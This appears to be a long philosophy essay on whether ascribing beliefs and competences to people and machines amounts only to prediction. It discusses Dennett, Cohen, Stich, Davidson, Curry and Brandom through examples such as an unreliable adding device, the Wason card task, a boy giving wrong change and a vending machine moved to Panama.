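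Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, worries instead that Dennett came to expect the machinery to explain too much. In 1969 he held that once we say that a woman is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react, we have said everything there is to say about her as a person, and that to go on to describe her nerves is to change the subject. Hornsby thinks this view was right and that Dennett abandoned it in the 1970s. The behaviour of gas molecules explains why a gas obeys the gas laws, but she denies that events in the brain could explain a person's reasons in the same way.

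Ascriptions of competence give her view some support. Suppose two mathematicians multiply seven by five, and one says "thirty-five" and the other "thirty-four". If neuroscientists traced every step that led to each answer, they would have explained both, perhaps equally well. They would still have to do the multiplication to find out which mathematician was right.

### A device that gets 98 sums right

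A technician finds an unlabelled device that takes two numbers and displays a third. She enters 100 different pairs of two-digit numbers, and the device displays the correct total for 98 of them. It shows 78 instead of 88 for 29 + 59, and 118 instead of 128 for 49 + 79. She considers two hypotheses. The *adder hypothesis* is that the device adds, with a 2 per cent chance of a random error each time. The *table hypothesis* is that it stores answers to these 100 sums, two of them wrong, and can do nothing else.

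The record is less probable if the device adds than if it has the table. If it adds with a 2 per cent slip rate, the chance of exactly two errors in 100 sums is 4,950 × 0.02² × 0.98⁹⁸, or about 27 per cent, where 4,950 is the number of ways to choose which two sums go wrong. If it has the table, the record was certain, including both wrong answers. But the technician wrote the table hypothesis to fit what she had already seen, just as we chose the lectern's beliefs to fit. The table also needs 100 entries to account for 100 answers, so it doesn't compress the record.

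She can decide between the hypotheses by repeating the two sums that the device got wrong. If the adder hypothesis is true, the chance that it will get both right is 0.98², or about 96 per cent, and the chance that it will get both wrong is 0.02², or one in 2,500. If the table hypothesis is true, it will certainly give the same two wrong answers.

She can also try new sums. The 90 two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs, and she has not tried 8,000 of them. An adder should get about 7,840 of these right, whereas the table has no entries for them and will leave the display blank.

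Repeating the whole test and looking only at the total score would not help her tell the adder from the table. Either device can be expected to get about 98 again, and only the location of the errors would differ. Readers of published tests of language models often have the same problem, because they know only the total.

So calling the device an adder goes well beyond its record, since it commits the technician to answers for thousands of sums that nobody has entered. But these commitments are all predictions. The two hypotheses fit the same observed behaviour and differ about what the device would do with other possible inputs, and the prediction-only view allows for that difference.

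A third hypothesis is that the device adds column by column, as children learn to, but drops the carry whenever both numbers end in nine. In both of the missed sums, the two numbers end in nine and the answer is ten too low. In 29 + 59, for example, nine and nine make eighteen, and writing down the eight without carrying the one gives 78. There are 81 such pairs, so if the technician happened to try only two of them, 79 remain untested.

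| Hypothesis | The two missed sums, repeated | The 8,000 untried sums |
|---|---|---|
| Adder with random slips | Both right (96% chance) | About 7,840 right |
| Table with two wrong entries | Both wrong | None right |
| Adder that drops a carry | Both wrong | 7,921 right |

The device that drops a carry would get more new sums right than the one that slips at random. Yet there are 81 sums that it cannot do, while there is no sum that the slipping adder cannot do. An accountant who enters each sum once should prefer the device that drops a carry. If she can enter each sum three times and take the majority answer, she should prefer the slipping adder, which would then fail on fewer than ten of the 8,000. Here, the difference between a slip and a gap in competence is practical, and further predictions capture it. (Saul Kripke devised harder cases, in which no further sum would help.)

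### Slips and limits

Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance depends on how a speaker would do without hindrances such as limited memory. A listener may reject the sentence about Germany every time she hears it, and Chomsky would still call this a performance error, because her trouble is with memory and not with grammar. With a pencil and paper she might well accept the sentence. His distinction therefore differs from the simple rule the device suggests, which counts an error as a slip if it goes away when you ask again and as a limit of competence if it comes back.

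Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Samuels and colleagues think this gives little reason to worry about human rationality, since nobody can do the whole calculation in five seconds. Given more time, most of these people could presumably have multiplied the numbers correctly.

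Overconfidence is harder to correct. When people say they are 100 per cent sure of their answers to hard factual questions, they are typically right only about 80 per cent of the time. Psychologists have warned people about this tendency and offered them money and French champagne for accuracy, without any significant effect. If the errors came from carelessness, one would expect these rewards to have reduced them.

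But it is not always easy to decide what counts as a hindrance. Suppose an engineer solders one wire in the device that drops a carry, and from then on it gets every sum right. We could say that it was an adder all along and a bad wire interfered with it, or that it could not do those 81 sums until she gave it the ability. If she instead made the table device add by installing an adding circuit, nobody would say that she had merely removed a hindrance. Two people can agree on what a device will do before and after every possible alteration and still disagree about which alterations are repairs and which are replacements.

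Sometimes a written specification determines what counts as an error. In the 1990s, Intel sold a Pentium processor that got certain divisions wrong every time because its lookup table was missing a few entries. In the online discussion *the rationality wars*, a commenter imagines Intel telling a customer that the chip does exactly what it does, and that anyone who expected something else is at fault. The commenter likens this to much of the debate about biases in reasoning. One objection in the discussion is that the chip failed to meet a written standard, IEEE 754, whereas there is no similar objective standard for rationality.

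### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that the standard for correct reasoning came from people's own intuitions. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2008), he argued that no experiment could show that normal people lack the competence to reason correctly. He was responding to psychologists who had described their findings as "bleak" for human rationality. Cohen noted that their subjects were students who go on to run the sophisticated institutions of modern civilisation.

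*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes one of the disputed findings, from Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. They showed people four cards, each with one half masked, and asked which masks they had to remove to find out whether this rule was true of the four cards: if there is a circle on the left, there is a circle on the right. The visible halves were a left half with a circle, a left half without one, a right half with a circle, and a right half without one.

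Only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule, so you have to unmask the card that shows a circle on the left and the one that shows no circle on the right. Of 128 university students, five gave this answer. Most commonly, they chose the card with a circle on the left, either alone or together with the card that showed a circle on the right. Unmasking the card with a circle on the right doesn't help, because it can't break the rule whatever is on its left.

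Some of those who had chosen only the left-hand circle then removed the mask from the card with no circle on the right and found a circle beneath it. They agreed that this card made the rule false, but many still insisted that they had not needed to see it.

Cohen accepted that people make such mistakes, and his argument was about where the standard for calling them mistakes comes from. He held that logicians ultimately justify principles of reasoning by relying on intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them. They can tolerate a few exceptions, as physicists tolerate gases that do not quite obey the ideal gas laws. A psychologist describing people's reasoning competence starts from the same intuitions and simplifies them in the same way, so she must arrive at the same principles. If people's competence were different, their intuitions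 would be different too, and logicians would have to revise the standard. Cohen therefore concluded that people's competence always matches the correct theory, "however often faulted in performance", which means that on his view 123 students made performance errors.

In another version of the task, which used envelopes and the rule "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", 22 out of 24 people answered correctly. This supports his view, since it looks as if people know how to test a conditional rule and something about circles makes it harder for them to do so.

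Dennett had described another possibility ten years before Cohen's article. He imagined a creature that follows *modus ponens*, the rule that takes you from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", on some subjects but not on others. He proposed crediting it with a separate rule for each subject on which it reasons correctly, rather than with the general rule. In the same way, the people in the stamp experiment may know only how to catch someone who underpays for postage. According to Samuels and colleagues, some evolutionary psychologists hold a view of this kind. They think natural selection gave us a special mechanism for detecting cheats, and that we do well on the versions of the task it can handle.

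So the choice between a general competence with interference and a set of narrow competences resembles the choice between the adder and the table, and testing people on new subject matter should help to decide it. So far, such tests have not clearly settled the question. Psychologists have tried many versions of the task, and Samuels and colleagues found no obvious feature that separates the versions people do well on from the ones they do badly on.

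Other critics attacked Cohen's account of the standard. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article in 1981 with 29 commentaries, including ones by Kahneman, Tversky, Wason and Stich. *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) later summarized his central claim that norms and ability cannot diverge because the same process determines both.

Stich objected that Cohen had assumed that everybody has the same competence. People in Alabama, Oxford and Shetland differ in their linguistic competence, and they may differ in how they reason too. If they do, Cohen's method will produce several sets of norms and no way to choose among them. One could say that each person's competence is correct for that person, but then no one could ever have a bad way of reasoning. One could go by the majority, but most people seem to ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to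 be followed by a more ordinary one, and they are wrong to do so. Stich would call a person's competence irrational if it led her to irrational inferences. (He also held that people can have irrational beliefs, which is a separate quarrel with Dennett.)

Cohen's picture works well for language. Samuels and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to ask whether a French speaker's grammar is more correct than a Chinese speaker's. Fluent speakers sometimes slip, but the grammar they have learned can't be incorrect. Cohen's argument requires reasoning to be like language, yet it does seem to make sense to ask whether one set of rules for reasoning is better than another.

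Stich thought that in practice we defer to experts in the relevant kind of reasoning. This fits how people behave when they learn statistics, but the experts have to be chosen carefully. Researchers asked staff and senior students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. They had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Among 1,000 people, one will be ill and about 50 healthy people will test positive, so the chance is about one in 51, or 2 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the group came close to this, while 45 per cent answered 95 per cent. A patient would take these people for experts, but a statistician would be a better choice for this question.

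Statistical training does not always help. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked people to rank several statements about her by probability. Among people with no background in statistics, 89 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". In a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford, 85 per cent did the same. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics of such experiments think that people misread the question. People may, for example, take "bank teller" to mean one who is *not* a feminist, and so answer a different question correctly.

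If the Stanford students did understand the question, they almost certainly knew the rule they broke, and most would presumably have withdrawn their answers if someone had reminded them of it. Cohen can cite this as a sign of their underlying competence. But it may only show that they can recognise the error afterwards, which is a different ability from avoiding it. Cohen treats these abilities as the same. A person can have the intuitions that make up the standard and still reason by a cruder method, just as someone can know how a well-cooked egg should taste without being able to cook one.

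### Competence without comprehension

The Stanford students understood probability better than their answers suggested. Dennett was more interested in the opposite case, which he later called "competence without comprehension". One of his examples, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), is the termite mound. Some mounds look remarkably like the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had drawings and could explain to his builders what each part was for. Termites build a large, well-made mound without an architect or a plan. Each termite responds to what it meets nearby, and none knows the good reasons for the way the mound is built.

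Dennett thought that Alan Turing had made the same discovery about arithmetic. A machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is, if someone has arranged its simple steps in the right order. So when the technician concludes that her device can add, she doesn't have to assume that it understands addition.

Dennett thought that understanding comes in degrees and consists of further competences, such as being able to explain a method, notice when it has gone wrong or adapt it to a new problem, rather than something separate from competence. A defender of the prediction-only view can welcome this, since each of these abilities supports its own predictions.

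An animal's behaviour in strange surroundings can reveal that it doesn't understand the choices it usually makes well. Stich describes a species of toad that learns, after a single bad experience, never again to eat a noxious species of millipede. If someone rolls small metal pellets past the same toad, it will keep swallowing them until it is stuffed. It chooses food well among the things that toads usually meet, but it has no idea why it should eat one thing and not another.

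Dennett's 1971 paper gives the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In a sense he possesses all the information in it, but not in a sense that would help anyone predict what he will do. The table device possesses the answers to 98 sums in a slightly better sense, because it can produce them on request.

The phrase "competence without comprehension" also fits Block's machine, if something can be competent at conversation while comprehending nothing. Whether that is possible depends on what conversation involves. We can check a total or inspect a termite mound without asking whether its maker understood it, but some tasks require understanding. A child who carries the one without knowing why can be fully competent at addition, but she would not be competent to teach another child why carrying works.

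## Whether interpretation depends on norms of rationality

Nobody can say that a child has added wrongly without relying on the rules of addition. Many philosophers think that ascribing beliefs and desires relies in a similar way on *norms of rationality*, which are standards for what a person ought to conclude from her evidence and what she ought to do given her aims. If they are right, it may seem to follow at once that an ascription is more than a prediction. But they may have any of three claims in mind:

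- *The method claim*: interpreters use norms of rationality to work out what an agent will do.
- *The truth claim*: norms help to fix which ascriptions are true.
- *The content claim*: an ascription itself says something about how the agent ought to think or act.

A defender of the prediction-only view can accept the method claim. A passenger can predict when her train will leave by checking the timetable, which lists when trains ought to leave. Her prediction that it will leave at 9.04 is still only a prediction, even though she got it from a norm. But when she says at 9.10 that the train is late, she is comparing it with the timetable as well as forecasting its movements. According to the content claim, ascriptions of belief or competence contain a comparison of this kind and also imply that the agent ought to meet the standard. If this is right, the prediction-only view is false.

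The truth claim threatens the view only if the norm is something other than predictive success. Dennett held that the most predictive interpretation is the true one, and by that rule two ascriptions that yield the same predictions are equally true. If the true interpretation were instead the one that makes the agent most reasonable, two ascriptions could yield the same predictions while one was true and the other false. Their meanings would then have to differ in something other than their predictions. That would defeat the prediction-only view even if neither ascription made any claim about how the agent ought to think.

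### Davidson's principle of charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held a truth claim of this stronger kind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who interprets strangers from scratch has to work out what their words mean and what they believe at the same time, because each depends on the other.
2. She can do this only if she assumes that most of their beliefs are true and consistent by her own standards.
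3. A person believes whatever the best interpretation of this kind would ascribe to him.
4. So anyone who has beliefs has mostly true and consistent ones, and norms of rationality govern every ascription.

A linguist in Lisbon who knows no Portuguese hears a man say "está a chover" whenever it rains. If he believes that it is raining, his words probably mean "it's raining". But if he believes that the weather is dry whenever he gets wet, the same words could mean "it's dry". Asking him would not help, because she would have to interpret his answer too. She can start by assuming that he believes it is raining when it is, and philosophers call this kind of assumption the *principle of charity*.

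Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, reads Davidson as holding that the right interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most intelligible as a rational agent. Davidson wrote that any theory of what people believe is "necessarily governed by concern for consistency and general coherence with the truth", and that this separates it from theories about mindless objects. He later added that interpreters must communicate with each other about objects they can both observe. This forces them to think of themselves as living in a shared world, and to suppose that it includes facts about what each of them believes.

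Dennett also thought that nobody could ascribe beliefs without assuming a good deal of rationality, but for him the purpose of the assumption was prediction, which Davidson considered "something of a red herring". Dennett thought that when two conflicting interpretations predict a person equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. As Curry explains, Davidson thought that one of them would have to be wrong, because they could not make the person equally intelligible even if they were equally predictive.

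If Davidson was right about that, the prediction-only view is false. But his argument from charity shows at most that an interpreter must find plenty of truth and consistency in what people believe, and two rival interpretations may both meet that requirement. Suppose a man gives up a good job to look after his father. One friend says he did it out of love and another says he did it out of duty, but they agree about everything he would do in any circumstances. He is perfectly reasonable on both accounts. Davidson compared harmless differences between interpretations to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but love and duty do not look like two names for one motive. If there is a fact about which of them moved this man, we cannot learn it from the principle of charity.

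Davidson's theory also does not imply the content claim. Timothy Schroeder, whose criticism Curry discusses, pointed out that one can classify things by a standard without implying that they ought to meet it. A packer who sorts eggs by weight doesn't think the small ones ought to be heavier. Similarly, Davidson counts a creature as a believer only if it is mostly rational, but it does not follow that the creature ought to be rational. In Schroeder's terms, Davidson has a normative "categorization scheme" but no "force-maker", meaning whatever would give people a reason to comply.

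Curry replies that Davidson's "ought" applies to the interpreter, who ought to choose the interpretation that makes the person most intelligible. Schroeder had expected this reply, and pointed out that astronomers ought to interpret radio signals correctly too, yet nobody concludes that there is anything normative about quasars. Curry answers that a quasar exists however anyone interprets its signals, whereas on Davidson's view beliefs exist only in relation to interpretation. This may rescue Davidson's claim that the mind is different from the rest of nature, but the obligation still concerns how a linguist ought to interpret the man in the rain, not how the man ought to think about the weather.

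### Where Dennett put the norm

Dennett noticed in 1971 that the concept of belief seems to have a normative side that is hard to pin down. If I tell you that I believe the bridge is safe, I seem to imply that you ought to believe it too, but if you tell someone else that I believe it, you don't imply that they ought to. Dennett did not think that the norm could be an instruction to believe the truth. If the instruction means that people should believe only what they have convincing evidence for, he thought it amounted to telling them to believe only what they believe to be true. If it means that they should believe only what is true, he thought nobody could obey it.

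He concluded that the normative element belongs to "the preconditions for the ascription of belief". In general, what a creature believes must be true, and what it says it believes must be what it does believe. If a creature broke either condition most of the time, there would be no point in ascribing beliefs or avowals to it at all. The preconditions bring two norms: having good evidence for one's beliefs, and reporting them accurately and sincerely. Someone who asserts that a bridge is safe may therefore have to give evidence that it is safe and show by her conduct that she believes it, for instance by walking across it.

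This is a truth claim, but it concerns a creature's beliefs as a whole and implies little about any one of them. Dennett's remark that intentional predictions have a "normative or logical basis" is a method claim. A defender of the prediction-only view can accept all of this.

Another passage in the 1971 paper is harder for the defender to answer. Dennett imagined a neurological theory that could predict every sentence to which a certain man would assent. He denied that this success would show that the theory had identified the man's beliefs. It might have identified only "a set of assent-inducers", and to decide which, we would have to ask how consistent, reasonable and true the sentences were. So people who agreed about every assent could still disagree about whether the man believed what he assented to. The defender can reply that beliefs predict more than assents. If the man says yes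 to "the ice is thin" and then walks out onto it, a prediction based on his believing it has failed. But Dennett asked how reasonable the man's opinions were, not whether they predicted what he would do.

The same pages come close to the content claim. Dennett observed that a man who says something and then refuses to accept what logically follows from it "comes in for criticism" and can't cite any rule that excuses him. Perhaps, then, to say that someone believes something is to say that he ought to accept its consequences. But the criticism may come from the ascription together with a separate norm of consistency. Similarly, officials will exclude a boxer who weighs 72 kilos from a class with a limit of 70, but the rule that excludes him is not part of what is meant by saying that he weighs 72 kilos.

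### What she ought to believe and what you would believe

By 1987 Dennett was describing two rival rules for interpreters, in a passage that Fodor and Lepore quote. The *Normative Principle* is to ascribe the beliefs and desires that a creature ought to have in its circumstances. The *Projective Principle* is to ascribe the ones you suppose you would have in its place.

The two rules give different results whenever the interpreter expects to make mistakes herself. Suppose you want to predict what one of the Harvard medical staff or students will say is the chance that a patient who tests positive for the rare disease has it. Under the Normative Principle, you should ascribe to him the correct answer, about 2 per cent. Under the Projective Principle, you will ascribe to him the answer 95 per cent if you are prone to the usual error. The second prediction would have been right more than twice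 as often. A statistician would predict 2 per cent under either rule, unless she remembered once making the usual error herself.

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) gives two examples that favour projection over perfect rationality. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to halt an operation that led to an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent safety engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger, but nobody could have derived it at the time, because the derivation needed a theorem that was proved six months later. Otto, a lesser employee, had to memorise a short list of instructions, including one to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. The light flashed and he did nothing. It is no excuse for Otto to say that he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to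 evacuate.

Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew. We accept that Oscar did not believe the equation, because we can easily imagine being in his position. We can't imagine being in Otto's, so we look for a hidden motive or suspect that he never learned the list. Stich thinks the philosopher W. V. Quine, whom Dennett had claimed as an ally, held this view that we interpret people by imagining ourselves in their position. Quine thought that obvious inconsistency was a sign of bad interpretation, but he did not say the same of every inconsistency.

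Projection fares worse as a theory of what ascriptions mean. Fodor and Lepore consider the proposal that when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", he means that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say that it is raining. Suppose Smith's three-year-old hears him talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction, the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The child correctly thinks that his father has some beliefs about this distinction that the child could not express. If the proposal were right, the child would be contradicting himself, because he would be thinking that his father is in a state that would normally make the child say something he cannot say. The proposal absurdly makes what Smith can believe depend on what his son can say. In any case, it contains no "ought", and whether John's state resembles one of Smith's looks like an ordinary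 factual question.

### Predicting people who are not rational

Fodor and Lepore direct most of their criticism at the Normative Principle. Dennett had argued that an interpreter must suppose that a creature believes whatever follows from its beliefs, since otherwise she could not rule out its doing something "utterly stupid" and so could not predict its behaviour. Fodor and Lepore reply that knowing a creature's beliefs would still help her predict what it does if it drew the obvious conclusion 87 per cent of the time.

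They also point out that people can predict one another's irrational behaviour. Everyone knows that the Moon looks larger near the horizon, so we can predict that a stranger will see it that way, although psychologists are not sure whether any inference is involved, let alone a good one. Some chess players regularly overlook knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. An opponent who has noticed this can set a trap without knowing what is wrong with those players' planning. You can expect tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy reliably intends to deliver it and people generally do what they intend, even if you have never asked whether delivering papers is rational for him.

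In each case the predictor relies on a regularity about mental states rather than a norm. If being in state A reliably leads people into state B, we can predict B from A whether or not the step is reasonable. An example Dennett used in 1971 supports this point. He imagined training a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures and then showing him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Dennett predicted that the man would fall for the illusion, and called this an intentional prediction. Making it requires knowing how such lines look to people, which no norm of rationality specifies.

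One reply is that predictions of this sort work only against a background of rationality. The player who overlooks forks must still want to keep his queen, know how the pieces move and choose his moves with some purpose. Fodor and Lepore acknowledge this reply but ask for an argument that the background consists of rationality and not merely of more regularities. Dennett's transcendental argument doesn't provide one. So applying norms of rationality seems to be a very useful method of prediction but not the only one, and the method claim is true only if it allows for exceptions.

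Dennett's further reason for thinking that beliefs must be mostly true was that natural selection would not favour creatures whose beliefs were mostly false. Stich doubts this, because an animal with many foods to choose from may do well if it concludes from one bout of sickness that everything similar is poisonous. Most of the resulting beliefs will be false, but they will keep it alive. Fodor and Lepore add that even a sound evolutionary argument would prove the wrong thing, because whether a species evolved to have true beliefs is a question of fact about its history. If the argument worked, they say, we could refute scepticism about human knowledge "by consulting the fossil record".

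One might instead propose that it is part of the meaning of "belief" that a creature's beliefs are mostly true. Fodor and Lepore reply that we may then have "shmeliefs" rather than beliefs. Shmeliefs are like beliefs in what they are about and what they lead us to do, except that it is logically possible for most of them to be false. Nothing would change if we found out that we had been shmelieving all along. This is a good objection to any attempt to prove that we are rational from the meaning of "belief". But it applies to the idea that an interpreter must represent people as *being* rational, and someone who holds the content claim need not do that, since one can say that a person ought to have drawn a conclusion while knowing that she didn't.

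### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich describes a neighbourhood boy who sells him a drink and gives him two cents too little in change. According to Dennett's 1971 paper, people surprised in this way first look for a false belief or an unexpected desire. Stich says that this is "just wrong". He first assumes that the boy "is not yet very good at doing sums in his head", not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

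The example is part of Stich's broader objection that if we replaced our everyday notion of belief with that of an ideally rational system, we could not describe our mistakes or explain how we learn to avoid them. He imagines an astronaut who has sent his craft into a dangerous spin. The astronaut may have made a slip when calculating the setting by hand because the computer was down, or he may have forgotten to allow for a nearby asteroid that he could see through the window. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither makes sense if the astronaut is ideally rational.

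Dennett's response, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), appeared directly after Stich's essay in the same volume of *Philosophical Topics*. He had held since 1971 that intentional explanation cannot accommodate breakdowns or poor design, so that one has to explain an error by examining how the agent works. Suppose that the drink costs ten cents and the boy gives thirteen cents change for a quarter. A defender of Dennett's position can treat him as a rational agent who thinks he has given the right change and wants to be honest, and so predict that he will probably be surprised and hand over two more cents if you show him the coins. But you can't predict in this way that he would be short by two cents rather than five. It is also hard to say which belief the slip consisted in, because if he believed for a moment that 25 minus 10 is 13, he would deny it as soon as you asked him. To explain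 the two cents, you would have to take the design stance and find out how he subtracts.

I think this answers Stich's question about how to explain the error better than it answers his point about ordinary language. People who say the boy is bad at sums don't know how he subtracts, or claim to. They ascribe a limited competence to him, which is neither a belief nor a desire and doesn't presuppose that he is fully rational. Stich's own description also relies on a norm, since the change the boy gave was wrong only by the standard of arithmetic. Stich has shown that we can interpret the boy without pretending he is perfectly rational, but he hasn't shown that we can do so without any standard.

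Whether the standard carries an "ought" is a further question. A defender of the prediction-only view could say that "he is bad at sums" predicts that his answers will often differ from the results of subtraction. It is a fact of arithmetic that 25 minus 10 is 15, and it obliges nobody to do anything. So the defender can treat "wrong" as the packer treats "small", as a way of sorting answers. What this leaves out is that the boy was *trying* to give the right change. If he had been calling out numbers for fun, "thirteen" would still have differed from fifteen, but it would not have been his mistake. The defender must therefore explain what it is for him to be trying, and explain it without the idea that some of his answers would be failures. (Others think that a standard can come from a thing's function, which would explain how a device that isn't trying to do anything can get a sum wrong.)

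### A parishioner with doubts

Curry thinks there is no single norm for deciding what a person believes, although Davidson and Dennett each proposed one. He imagines a priest and a deacon discussing a Catholic parishioner. She asks awkward questions at Bible study and has said that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". She also recites the creed at mass every Sunday and never misses a parish barbecue. The deacon concludes that she does not believe in the resurrection, and the priest concludes that she does. They agree completely about her moment-to-moment thoughts, her feelings and her actions. They differ because the deacon thinks belief requires docile acceptance, while the priest thinks its surest sign is thoughtful participation in the life of the Church.

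Curry brings together psychological evidence that such differences are common. Members of collectivist cultures are less likely than members of individualist ones to ascribe abnormal beliefs to their compatriots. People also have a more nuanced picture of their own group's beliefs than of outsiders', even when the group is just people who share a hobby. Besides predicting behaviour, people ascribe beliefs to judge others, influence their behaviour and manage what third parties think of them. Someone who wants to understand his wife may think slowly about what she in particular believes, while someone who wants to put a suspicious stranger in his place may be content with a stereotype.

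Curry concludes from this that the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model but not relative to the deacon's, and that both men may be right. The evidence only partly supports him. It shows that people apply different standards, but Dennett could accept that and still say that the more predictive standard is correct. Curry expects most disagreements to be slight, because members of a society learn to ascribe beliefs in similar ways.

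The prediction-only view can handle this case, although the two men agree about the parishioner's behaviour and disagree about her belief. The priest may mean by "she believes" that she will keep coming to mass and reciting the creed, and the deacon may mean by "she doesn't believe" that she will keep asking questions. Both predictions are true, and they do not conflict. The two men then disagree only about how to treat her. The deacon wants to instil a belief he thinks she lacks, and the priest wants to strengthen one he thinks she has. The case does not establish the content claim either. On the account Curry prefers, an ascription is true if the person's dispositions match the ascriber's model closely enough, and sorting people this way implies nothing about how they ought to be.

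### Norms behind the stance

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher best known for *Making It Explicit* (1994), objected that Dennett's intentional stance seems to presuppose norms for interpreters and can't explain where they come from. Dennett explains what it is to have beliefs by describing an interpreter who takes a stance, but an interpreter can take a stance well or badly. For example, a player who credits a chess program with a desire to lose has taken the stance incorrectly. If we explain her error by saying that a second interpreter would judge it to be one, we need a third interpreter to judge the second, and so on.

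Dennett's obvious answer is that failed predictions correct the player. She will expect the program to throw away its queen, and it won't. Brandom could reply that a failed prediction corrects her only if she treats it as a reason to change her mind, and that treating something as a reason already involves a norm. This seems to me a fair objection to explaining all norms of thought in terms of stances. It is much weaker against the prediction-only view, because a weather forecaster also ought to change her mind when her forecasts fail, and her forecasts are still about the weather.

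Brandom's own theory is a more direct challenge, because it includes the content claim. In his view, to say that Ruth believes the shop is shut is to attribute a *commitment* to her. She may have to defend it if asked for reasons, and she is bound by its consequences, whether or not she has noticed them. This fits how people argue. If Ruth says the shop is shut and then sets out to buy milk there, her neighbour can call her inconsistent as well as unpredictable. The theory fits Dennett's mouse less well, because we say the mouse believes there is a cat to the left, but nobody asks it for reasons or complains if it ignores the consequences. So either "believes" means something different for mice, as Brandom is willing to accept, or we add the commitment when we interpret creatures who can talk.

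### Ascriptions that people live up to

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think that people make one another predictable. Curry cites McGeer's work for the view that ascribing beliefs helps to regulate how believers lead their lives. Zawidzki calls the wider process *mindshaping*, which includes imitation, teaching, conforming to norms and telling stories about oneself that one then tries to live up to. He argues that it makes people more alike in what they believe and in what they think having a given belief involves.

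The shaping view offers another explanation of why the intentional stance works. Dennett credited evolution with making people predictable, but on this view parents and teachers are responsible for much of that predictability. When a child says she wants to win and then gives away her pieces, they tell her that nobody who wants to win plays like that. A few years of such corrections make her much easier to predict.

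It also means that people do not always respond to a failed ascription as they would to a failed forecast. If a forecaster predicts rain and the day is dry, she revises her opinion. If a teacher says that a pupil can do fractions and the pupil gets one wrong, the teacher may hand back the page and say, "You know how to do this." She keeps the ascription and tries to change what the pupil does. Similarly, when an officer tells recruits that they will report at six, his statement has the form of a prediction, but he does not treat it as mistaken if they arrive at seven.

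The resemblance is incomplete. An order remains in force however many people disobey it, but a teacher whose pupil gets every fraction wrong for a month will eventually admit that he can't do them. When she said he could, she must therefore have been making a claim that could turn out false, whatever else she was doing. A remark can also change someone's behaviour without that change being part of what the remark means, as when "There is a bear behind you" makes people run.

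One way to separate what a sentence means from what people do by saying it is to put it after an "if". Suppose the customer at the lemonade stand tells his wife, "If that boy can subtract, then he made a slip just now." The customer has not asserted that the boy can subtract, encouraged him, or held him to anything, so the remark does no shaping. But if he later learns from the boy's teacher that the boy can subtract, he is entitled to conclude that the thirteen cents was a slip. That conclusion follows only if "he can subtract" means the same when the teacher says it as it did after the "if".

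By this test, shaping is something people do with an ascription, not part of its content, so McGeer and Zawidzki can be right about what ascriptions are for without refuting the prediction-only view. The connection between being able to subtract and having made a slip passes the test, so a defender of the view has to show that it is a prediction too. The natural candidate is that the boy would have handed over fifteen cents if he had been less hurried or had counted again. Whether calling an answer a slip is always a prediction of this sort depends on whether two people could agree about everything the boy would do, hurried or not, and still disagree about which of his answers were mistakes.

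## Ascriptions that fit the same behaviour but disagree about error

Two people can agree about everything a machine will do and still disagree about which of its responses are mistakes. In the 1980s Dennett gave the example of a soft-drink machine built in the United States to take quarters. A quarter puts the machine's coin tester into a certain state, which releases a drink, and a metal slug of the right size and weight does the same. An engineer who knows how the tester works can predict which slugs it will accept, and the same physics explains why it accepts slugs and quarters. Accepting a slug is a mistake only because the people who designed, bought and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

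Now someone ships the machine to Panama to take quarter-balboas. These have their own design and lettering, but a coin dealer had told Dennett that vending machines could not tell the ones minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints made them from the same stock. The machine treats every coin and slug exactly as it did at home. But at home a quarter-balboa was a kind of slug, and in Panama it is the coin the machine is there to accept, while a US quarter is now the slug. (Panamanians in fact use US coins too, so we have to suppose that the new owner's bank refuses them.)

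One observer calls the machine a quarter detector and another calls it a quarter-balboa detector. Both predict the same response to any object that could go in the slot, so their ascriptions meet the strictest of the three grades of predictive equivalence. But they disagree about error. If the machine accepts a quarter-balboa, the first observer counts that as a mistake and the second counts it as correct, and their verdicts are reversed if it accepts a quarter.

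### What the machine is for

Dennett asked when a coin tester moved from the United States to Panama stops detecting quarters and starts detecting quarter-balboas. Suppose it counts the coins it accepts, has reached 1,435,792 after ten years, and isn't reset for the move. When it accepts its first quarter-balboa, it may have correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or it may have mistaken one for a quarter out of habit. Inspecting its parts would not show which, because a machine built for the Panamanian government could have identical parts.

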